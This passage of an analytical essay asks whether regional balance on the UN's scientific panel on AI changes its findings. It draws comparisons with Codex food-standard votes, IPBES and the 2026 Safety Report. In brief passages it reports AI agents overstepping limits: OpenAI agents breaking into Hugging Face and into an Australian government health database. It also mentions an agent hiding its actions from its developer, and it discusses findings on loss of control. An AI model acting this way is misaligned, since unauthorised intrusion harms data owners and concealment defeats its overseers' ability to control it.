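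Choosing people for variety may mean choosing some who know less, which the formula can take into account. If the errors of the more varied panel's members had twice the variance, their 13.6 judgements would be equivalent to about 6.8 of the original kind, still more than the less varied panel's 4.5. With three times the variance, the figure would be about 4.5, and the variety would bring no gain.

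The formula also assumes a plain average, and the geometric mean of odds meets this condition because it is a plain average of log odds. Less realistically, the formula assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated. It also covers only estimates, and a panel that debates a paragraph until most members can accept it may lose the independent views it started with. A chair could preserve some of them by collecting private estimates before the discussion.

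On some subjects, a regionally mixed panel probably does make fewer shared mistakes. The Panel's preliminary report cites research in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Forty experts who had tested AI only in English could all miss a failure like that. The report also compares employment studies, which show a relative decline of roughly 15 per cent for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI but almost no effect in Denmark. Experts who knew only the American figures would all err in the same direction.

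It is less clear that this carries over to loss of control. An agent that hides its actions from its developer does so on the developer's machines. Members from Chile and Finland would have to rely on the same few published tests, so regional balance would not change the evidence available to them. The Panel itself says that the evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings.

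### What a nationality leaves out

Nationality is a poor stand-in for independence when people from different countries have learned from the same teachers, worked in the same places or relied on the same data. The Panel's list of members suggests that many have such ties. The members from Senegal and Latvia count towards different regional groups, but both teach at Princeton. The Egyptian member and one of the Germans are both professors at ETH Zürich. The Korean, Latvian and Mexican members all have doctorates from American universities (MIT, Stanford and Tulane, respectively).

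Seven members from outside the Western group hold university posts in countries that belong to it. They come from Senegal, Latvia, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Burkina Faso, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The seven don't include Maria Ressa, the Filipino co-chair, who is both a journalist and a professor at Columbia. Counting these seven by where they work gives the Western group 22 seats and Africa four. The member from Burkina Faso also co-founded an AI centre at a university there, so he could reasonably still be counted under Africa, but the Western group would still have a simple majority with 21 seats.

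The American share changes most. The Panel lists two members under the United States, but eight, including Ressa, have posts at American universities. Three more work for Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind. So 11 of the 40 members have a professional tie to an American university or technology company, although the limit is two per nationality. A count by nationality leaves out these ties, as it does for the IPCC's authors. The ties don't show that any member would bias a finding.

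Nationality is also a poor guide to expertise. None of the 40 profiles mentions work on biological weapons or biosecurity, though profiles of two or three sentences can easily omit it. If the Panel lacks that expertise, moving a seat from one region to another will not add it unless someone looks for it. The resolution's requirement for an interdisciplinary perspective is more useful here than its requirement for geographical balance.

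Members' opinions are the hardest thing to infer from their region. Members from developing countries don't necessarily put development first. Ressa, for example, said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", according to UN News (2026). Her co-chair, a Canadian, has been giving similar warnings for years. The Panel has published no individual estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether its members' views differ more between regions than within them.

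The Panel could find out fairly easily by asking each member for a private estimate on a few narrow questions, then comparing how the answers vary by region, employer and discipline. With only three members from Eastern Europe and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, it could learn little about those two groups. It might still learn whether, for example, the computer scientists agree with one another more than the African members do. If so, another philosopher or epidemiologist might add more independence than a member from another country.

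## Whose view of risk prevails

Seats and thresholds can change a finding in principle. It is harder to tell whether they do in practice, because a body's members, rules and evidence usually change together. The most useful cases are those in which only one of these changed much, and there is one such case in food safety and one in biodiversity.

### Two narrow votes on meat

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards for two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. A separate committee of scientists, JECFA, works out how much residue of a veterinary drug people can safely eat. Governments in the Commission then decide whether to adopt a limit on that basis. They try to reach consensus but can vote. Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has used Codex standards as a benchmark when one country challenges another's import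 ban.

In the late 1980s JECFA concluded that residues of five growth hormones in beef posed no danger to consumers if farmers used the hormones properly. The United States and other beef exporters wanted standards based on this advice. They took a residue-based approach, which treats meat as safe if too little of a drug is left in it to do harm. The European Community had banned the hormones and took a precautionary approach, which allows a ban while doubts remain and puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the drug. The Codex Alimentarius Commission rejected the standards in 1991 but adopted them in July 1995 by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

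The scientists' advice had hardly changed in those four years, so it does not explain the reversal. Different delegations voted, and the new WTO rules had made a Codex standard much more valuable to exporters. If two of the 33 had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the standards would have failed.

Several years of talks on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, produced no consensus. In July 2012 the Commission adopted limits for it by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, so one switched vote would have blocked them. The United States, Canada, Australia and Brazil argued for the limits, and the European Union, China and Russia argued against them. Both ballots were secret, so there is no record of how each delegation voted.

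Region explains little of this. Canada and Australia belong to the same UN group as most of the EU but sided with Brazil, while China sided with the Europeans. Trade and domestic law explain more, since the EU and China had banned ractopamine at home and the leading supporters wanted to export meat.

The opponents had scientific arguments too. The EU's food safety authority objected that JECFA's safe dose relied on a study of six volunteers, one of whom dropped out. China pointed out that its people eat a lot of pig offal, where residues are higher (the Codex limit for kidney is nine times the limit for muscle). JECFA examined data from Chinese pigs in 2010 and kept its limits, but a committee drawn only from countries where people mostly eat the muscle might not have thought to look.

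The Codex votes therefore only partly support the claim about membership. The make-up of the majority decided which risk framework the standards expressed, but it did not change JECFA's finding about residues or persuade the outvoted countries. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the European hormone ban lacked a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban anyway and accepted American tariffs.

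### A change of words on biodiversity

The biodiversity platform IPBES replaced its central concept, "ecosystem services", without a vote. The term refers to the benefits that people get from nature, such as pollination and clean water. Ecologists and economists developed the idea, partly to show finance ministries what a forest or a wetland is worth. When governments negotiated the platform's conceptual framework in 2013, Bolivia objected to treating nature as a supplier of services and pressed for the idea of Mother Earth. The framework they adopted allowed for both ideas. By 2017 the platform's experts had moved to a broader term, "nature's contributions to people".

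The Argentine ecologist Sandra Díaz and her colleagues defended the change in the journal *Science* in 2018. They argued that research on ecosystem services had relied too heavily on ecology and economics and left out much of the social sciences, the humanities, and Indigenous and local knowledge. They also wanted culture considered throughout the analysis, whereas earlier work had treated it as one type of service among several.

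Critics, including Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, and the Dutch ecologist Rudolf de Groot, answered that researchers in the field had studied cultural and non-monetary values for years. They thought the new term duplicated an idea that governments had only just begun to use. Their objection had some merit, since most of the platform's 18 categories of contribution resemble items on older lists of services.

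Bolivia made its case for the new term in the plenary, where every member government has a place, so the platform's equal regional seats do not clearly explain why the term was adopted. The experts also disagreed at least as much by discipline as by region. Wider participation changed which kinds of evidence counted and how the experts described the value of nature. There is no sign that it softened their warnings, since the 2019 assessment still warned of extinction on a vast scale.

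### What the Geneva consultations measured

The most direct evidence about priorities for AI comes from the written consultations before the Global Dialogue, in which governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. IT-Online, which carried the UN's announcement of the results, reports that transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, and that respondents asked in more than 500 submissions for the process to continue after July.

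Because of how the question was worded, the ranking shows what organisations want to work on, which may not be what they consider most dangerous. The OECD's published reply (2026) reproduces the form, in which the UN listed the themes from the General Assembly's resolution and asked each contributor to choose up to four that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A health ministry could think a man-made pandemic was the gravest danger and still choose capacity-building, because it can train laboratory staff but cannot test a frontier model.

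Contributors could tick more than half of the resolution's seven themes. If 90 governments out of 100 ticked capacity-building and 88 ticked safety, governments would have "ranked capacity-building first" even though nearly all of them also chose safety. Neither IT-Online nor Tanner and colleagues give percentages or the number of governments that replied, so the gap could be this small or very large.

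"Safety" is also a broad label. After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions jointly set out what they wanted from it in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They described sexual deepfakes and gendered disinformation as safety failures in their own right and asked for social audits and gender impact assessments. They also wanted a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and deploying AI, and prohibitions or moratoria on several uses, including systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The coalitions thus included catastrophic misuse, though they put present harms first. They treated human oversight of increasingly autonomous agents mainly as a question of who is accountable and how victims can get a remedy.

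In the consultations, priorities differed by type of contributor. Nobody has published a breakdown by region, but Aneja and Gupta found that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, so many of the contributors who put safety first were probably from developing countries. If so, a person's job may be a better guide to their priorities than their nationality, and an official and a campaigner from Nairobi would bring different concerns to the same seat.

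### Where governments stand

#### The United States

American officials have rejected global rules for AI in 2026 but still acknowledge some risks. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". In June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms", naming cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

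Helberg's position amounts to a risk framework, though he did not call it one. Under it, governments may work together on harms already identified, but anyone who wants rules against a harm that has not yet happened has to make the case for them. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or to constrain it "with new global governance structures" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Trump went further and called AI risks a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

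#### China

Chinese diplomats speak at the UN mostly about access and power. At the Global Dialogue, Ambassador Jia Guide asked governments to focus on capacity-building and to keep the UN as the main channel, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' own account, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides. He did not mention loss of control, but he was speaking in the session on AI divides, so the omission is weak evidence of how China views that risk.

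Although the Security Council meeting was about security, China's representative, Fu Cong, gave much of his attention to the "quest for digital hegemony" by certain major powers. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and told technology giants to submit to regulation by law and public oversight. Experts in the discussion held by Tanner and colleagues disagreed about how seriously Beijing takes catastrophic risk. Some thought Chinese policymakers would act only on evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Others thought the latest frontier models and recent American actions had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

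#### The European Union

In the EU's statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola promoted an "AI-first approach" for European industry. He also raised concerns about harm to children, attacks on power grids, energy and water use, financial instability and the threat to artists and journalists. He did not mention engineered pathogens or loss of control, but he said recent developments in frontier AI had made it more important to share information quickly.

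Viola said that the political debate on AI was outpacing the empirical one, and that governments were making decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. His clearest demand was that the UN Panel work free of outside influence and supply findings that are peer-reviewed and internationally validated. That standard would strengthen a report on jobs or child safety, but it would be hard to meet for dangers that only a few companies can test for.

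#### The G77 and African states

Uruguay's representative spoke for the Group of 77 and China when the Assembly appointed the UN Panel. She called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance and linked AI to public services, education, health and the UN's development goals, according to the United Nations. Her emphasis was on who takes part and who benefits. The group's ministers met in New York two days after the Security Council debate and pledged in G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) to advance peace and security, human rights and development "in a balanced manner", which leaves room for all three risk frameworks.

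At the Security Council, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries should do more than use technology designed elsewhere and receive standards they did little to shape. Her demand concerns procedure and is compatible with any view of which risks are gravest. Kenya signed the Finnish–Norwegian call to control frontier models, so African governments do not share a single position.

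Other governments openly mix the frameworks. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI.

#### One region, several positions

Western countries disagree with one another at least as much as they disagree with other regions. At the Security Council, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that AI executives' warnings of disaster were right and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports both his speech and that of Kratsios, who urged the opposite. The nationality of the UN Panel's 15 members from Western countries is therefore weak evidence of which framework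 they prefer.

Governments also change their emphasis with the setting. The United States and China argued about hegemony and global governance in New York, and in the same week they agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents. A forum may influence which concerns a government's diplomats raise as much as that government's membership influences what the forum produces.

### A study of eight jurisdictions

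*The Essential Convergence*, the Strategic Foresight Group report launched in Geneva in July, looks for agreement in written policy. Its researchers compared the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They found that policymakers use different words, such as existential, frontier or catastrophic risk, for much the same concerns, according to the ICT4Peace Foundation. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists five areas of convergence:

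- ways of measuring frontier models
- evaluation before deployment
- rigorous safety testing
- protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reporting of incidents

If the comparison is right, concern about extreme risks is not limited to rich Western countries. Experts at the Tanner discussion also thought that different forums were converging on risks, partly because of the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. But officials who read the two reports may only have picked up the same vocabulary.

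The study is limited as evidence, partly because the people who wrote it wanted a global compact on extreme risks and so had a reason to find agreement. Its eight jurisdictions cover 34 countries, of which one is in Africa, one is in Latin America and none is among the least developed. Sundeep Waslekar, the think tank's president, said at the launch that all countries prefer evaluation before deployment, but this overstates the US position. As Tanner and colleagues explain, the US order of June 2026 relies on voluntary access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

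A country's policy documents can also mention a risk that its diplomats do not prioritize when they meet. The Global Dialogue opened on the day of the launch, and the list of "emerging convergence" that its co-chairs later published leaves out frontier models and loss of control. Governments may agree that these dangers exist and still want to spend the two-day meeting on computing power and skills.

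### Did the UN dilute the warning?

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN process led only by scientists could dilute the material on risk. They argued that a UN report has to interest all 193 member states, many of which care more about missing AI's benefits than about its extreme dangers, so it has to cover much more than risk. Governments might accept such a broad report if they had helped to write it. Without their involvement, the material on risk would still be diluted, and the report would lack the political support that its breadth was meant to win.

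The UN then created almost exactly the body they had warned against. The Panel's preliminary report can be compared with the 2026 Safety Report. Independent scientists wrote both, but the Safety Report has a narrower scope and mostly Western writers.

| | UN Panel, July 2026 | Safety Report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Seven domains, including benefits | Eight types of risk |
| Subjects centred on possible catastrophes | One, shared with the environment | Three: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control |
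| Share of subjects | 14% | 38% |
| Loss of control | The risk "grows significantly" as agents gain freedom to act | Current systems lack the capabilities but are improving |
| Biological weapons | AI lowers the expertise needed; the size of the risk is poorly understood | AI gives expert-level instructions; some developers could not rule out helping novices |

The share of subjects devoted to catastrophic risk in the UN report is well under half that in the Safety Report. This measure is crude, because headings differ in length and the Panel also discusses loss of control under other headings. Part of the gap arises because the Safety Report's 2026 edition dropped six subjects, including privacy and the AI divide. Restoring them would lower the Safety Report's share for catastrophic risk from 38 to about 21 per cent.

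The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expressed, if anything, more alarm about loss of control than the Safety Report had five months earlier, and the two are close on biological weapons. The Panel describes its central warning as the failure of safeguards to keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that warning applies to catastrophic risks at least as much as to others. A minister with only ten minutes to read would probably come away more worried from the Panel's report, although most of it covers other subjects.

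The prediction about content was half right, because greater breadth reduced the space given to the warning but did not weaken it. The two bodies are hard to compare directly, however. The Safety Report covered evidence from before December 2025, while the Panel could use several more months of evidence. Bengio also chaired one body and co-chaired the other.

The Panel's record on political support is mixed. The Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, and Viola told the Global Dialogue that the Panel's findings had already made an important contribution. One participant in the Tanner discussion credited the Panel's report with taking the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. But the finding about control was not on the co-chairs' list of convergences. Governments might have found it harder to leave out if they had helped to draft it.

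### What else could explain the results

#### The mandate

The mandate explains the difference in scope better than membership does. The Assembly told the Panel to assess opportunities, risks and impacts, so it would have had to cover subjects such as schools and farms even if all 40 members had been American. The Dialogue's programme also follows the resolution closely. The United Nations matched each of the four clusters to numbered themes in the text, and it put safety in the same cluster as the compatibility of different countries' rules. France could bring frontier AI to the Security Council because the Council is responsible for security, and AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting focused on safety risks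 from increasingly capable AI. The 15 members sent delegates, as states had done in Geneva, but the Council's discussion was about catastrophe.

#### The chair

Bengio had a leading role in both reports, so his influence cannot explain why they differ in scope, though it might explain why their warnings are similar. He had the final say over one text, but the other needed broad agreement from 39 colleagues, including people from every UN region. If he had imposed his own view on them, some would probably have dissented publicly, and none has complained. His influence is easier to see outside the report. At the Security Council, Xinhua reported, he concentrated on the gravest threats and said that no country can contain them alone. Governments there heard the emphasis of one member, who is also the one most likely to be quoted.

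In September, France held the Council's monthly presidency, chose the subject and had its foreign minister chair the meeting. Under a different presidency, the same 15 members might not have discussed loss of control.

#### The secretariat

In the automatic transcript of the Dialogue's opening, United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres named four priorities, in the order safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, then spent longer on protecting children. The UN Innovation Network's account of the co-chairs' list of convergences includes children but omits frontier systems, which suggests that the UN's leadership does not decide what its forums conclude.

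#### Recent incidents

The effect of events is clearest within the Panel, because its 40 members, co-chairs and mandate stayed the same. In the summer, it planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, according to Tanner and colleagues. Within about two months it had given priority to loss of control, and its first brief, published in September, was on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, which gave a country without a leading AI developer its own reason to pay attention.

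The preliminary report came out before the breach and already contained the finding about control, so the incidents do not explain everything. They changed the finding's urgency and audience more than its substance.

#### Money and expertise

Donors' influence is harder to rule out, because the Panel has not published the size or conditions of their gifts. The donors it named have no obvious shared position on catastrophic risk that the report might reflect. Funding probably matters more at an earlier stage, by determining which research gets done. Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" in comparison.

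The simplest explanation of why a regionally mixed panel and a mostly Western group of writers gave similar warnings about loss of control is that both relied on experiments by a small number of companies and research groups, nearly all in rich countries. If membership influences the findings on frontier risk, it may do so mainly through who can run further experiments.

### What balance adds and what it costs

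People who favour regional balance make two claims for it. The first is that it draws attention to neglected harms, and the record supports this. China's question about offal led JECFA to examine data it had not considered, and Bolivia's objection helped to widen what counted as knowledge about nature. In AI, the UN Panel wrote at length about neglected languages and unequal access, while the Safety Report's mostly Northern team cut its material on the divide. The UN Panel's mandate required some of that breadth, so its membership does not explain all of it, but a panel can do little with a mandate to study language if none of its members can recognise a bad translation.

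The other claim, that regional balance makes findings legitimate and so leads governments to accept them, has less support. Balance did not win over the United States, which objected to the UN's involvement in AI. It probably did help with developing countries, which complain, as Wagner put it, that others write the standards. When Codex voted on hormone-treated beef in 1995, the winning side had the scientific evidence and a majority, but Europe did not accept the result, and its shops still do not sell such beef three decades later.

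The number of regions represented on a body has little to do with its speed, although critics of regional balance argue that it makes a body slow and its warnings weak. The UN Panel drew its members from all five regions and published a report within four months of its first meeting. The biological weapons talks and the climate panel's dispute over its timetable have dragged on because any government can refuse its consent. A small group of Western states with the same rule could be just as slow.

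The charge that regional balance blunts warnings about risk deserves more weight, because the Global Dialogue seems to support it. Its participants heard that engineers lack reliable ways of controlling highly autonomous systems, but its co-chairs reported agreement on development, divides, rights and cooperation. The Panel, however, had the same regional breadth and did not blunt that finding. Its members were experts who answered for their own judgement, while the delegates in Geneva represented governments, and their co-chairs were looking for points on which those governments agreed. Regionally balanced bodies can evidently treat the same danger very differently, depending on whether their members are experts or officials.

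Giving every state an equal vote has led to a different problem, a lack of consensus. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). They had taken opposite sides over the Panel in February. Developing countries were also divided. With only 79 votes in favour, at least 50 of the G77's more than 130 members did not vote for the draft.

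The majority was large enough to pass the text, but the objectors included the United States, which has authority over most frontier developers, and the 27 EU member states, which have adopted common rules for AI. As with the hormone standards, a majority can adopt a text over the objections of the states whose cooperation it would need.
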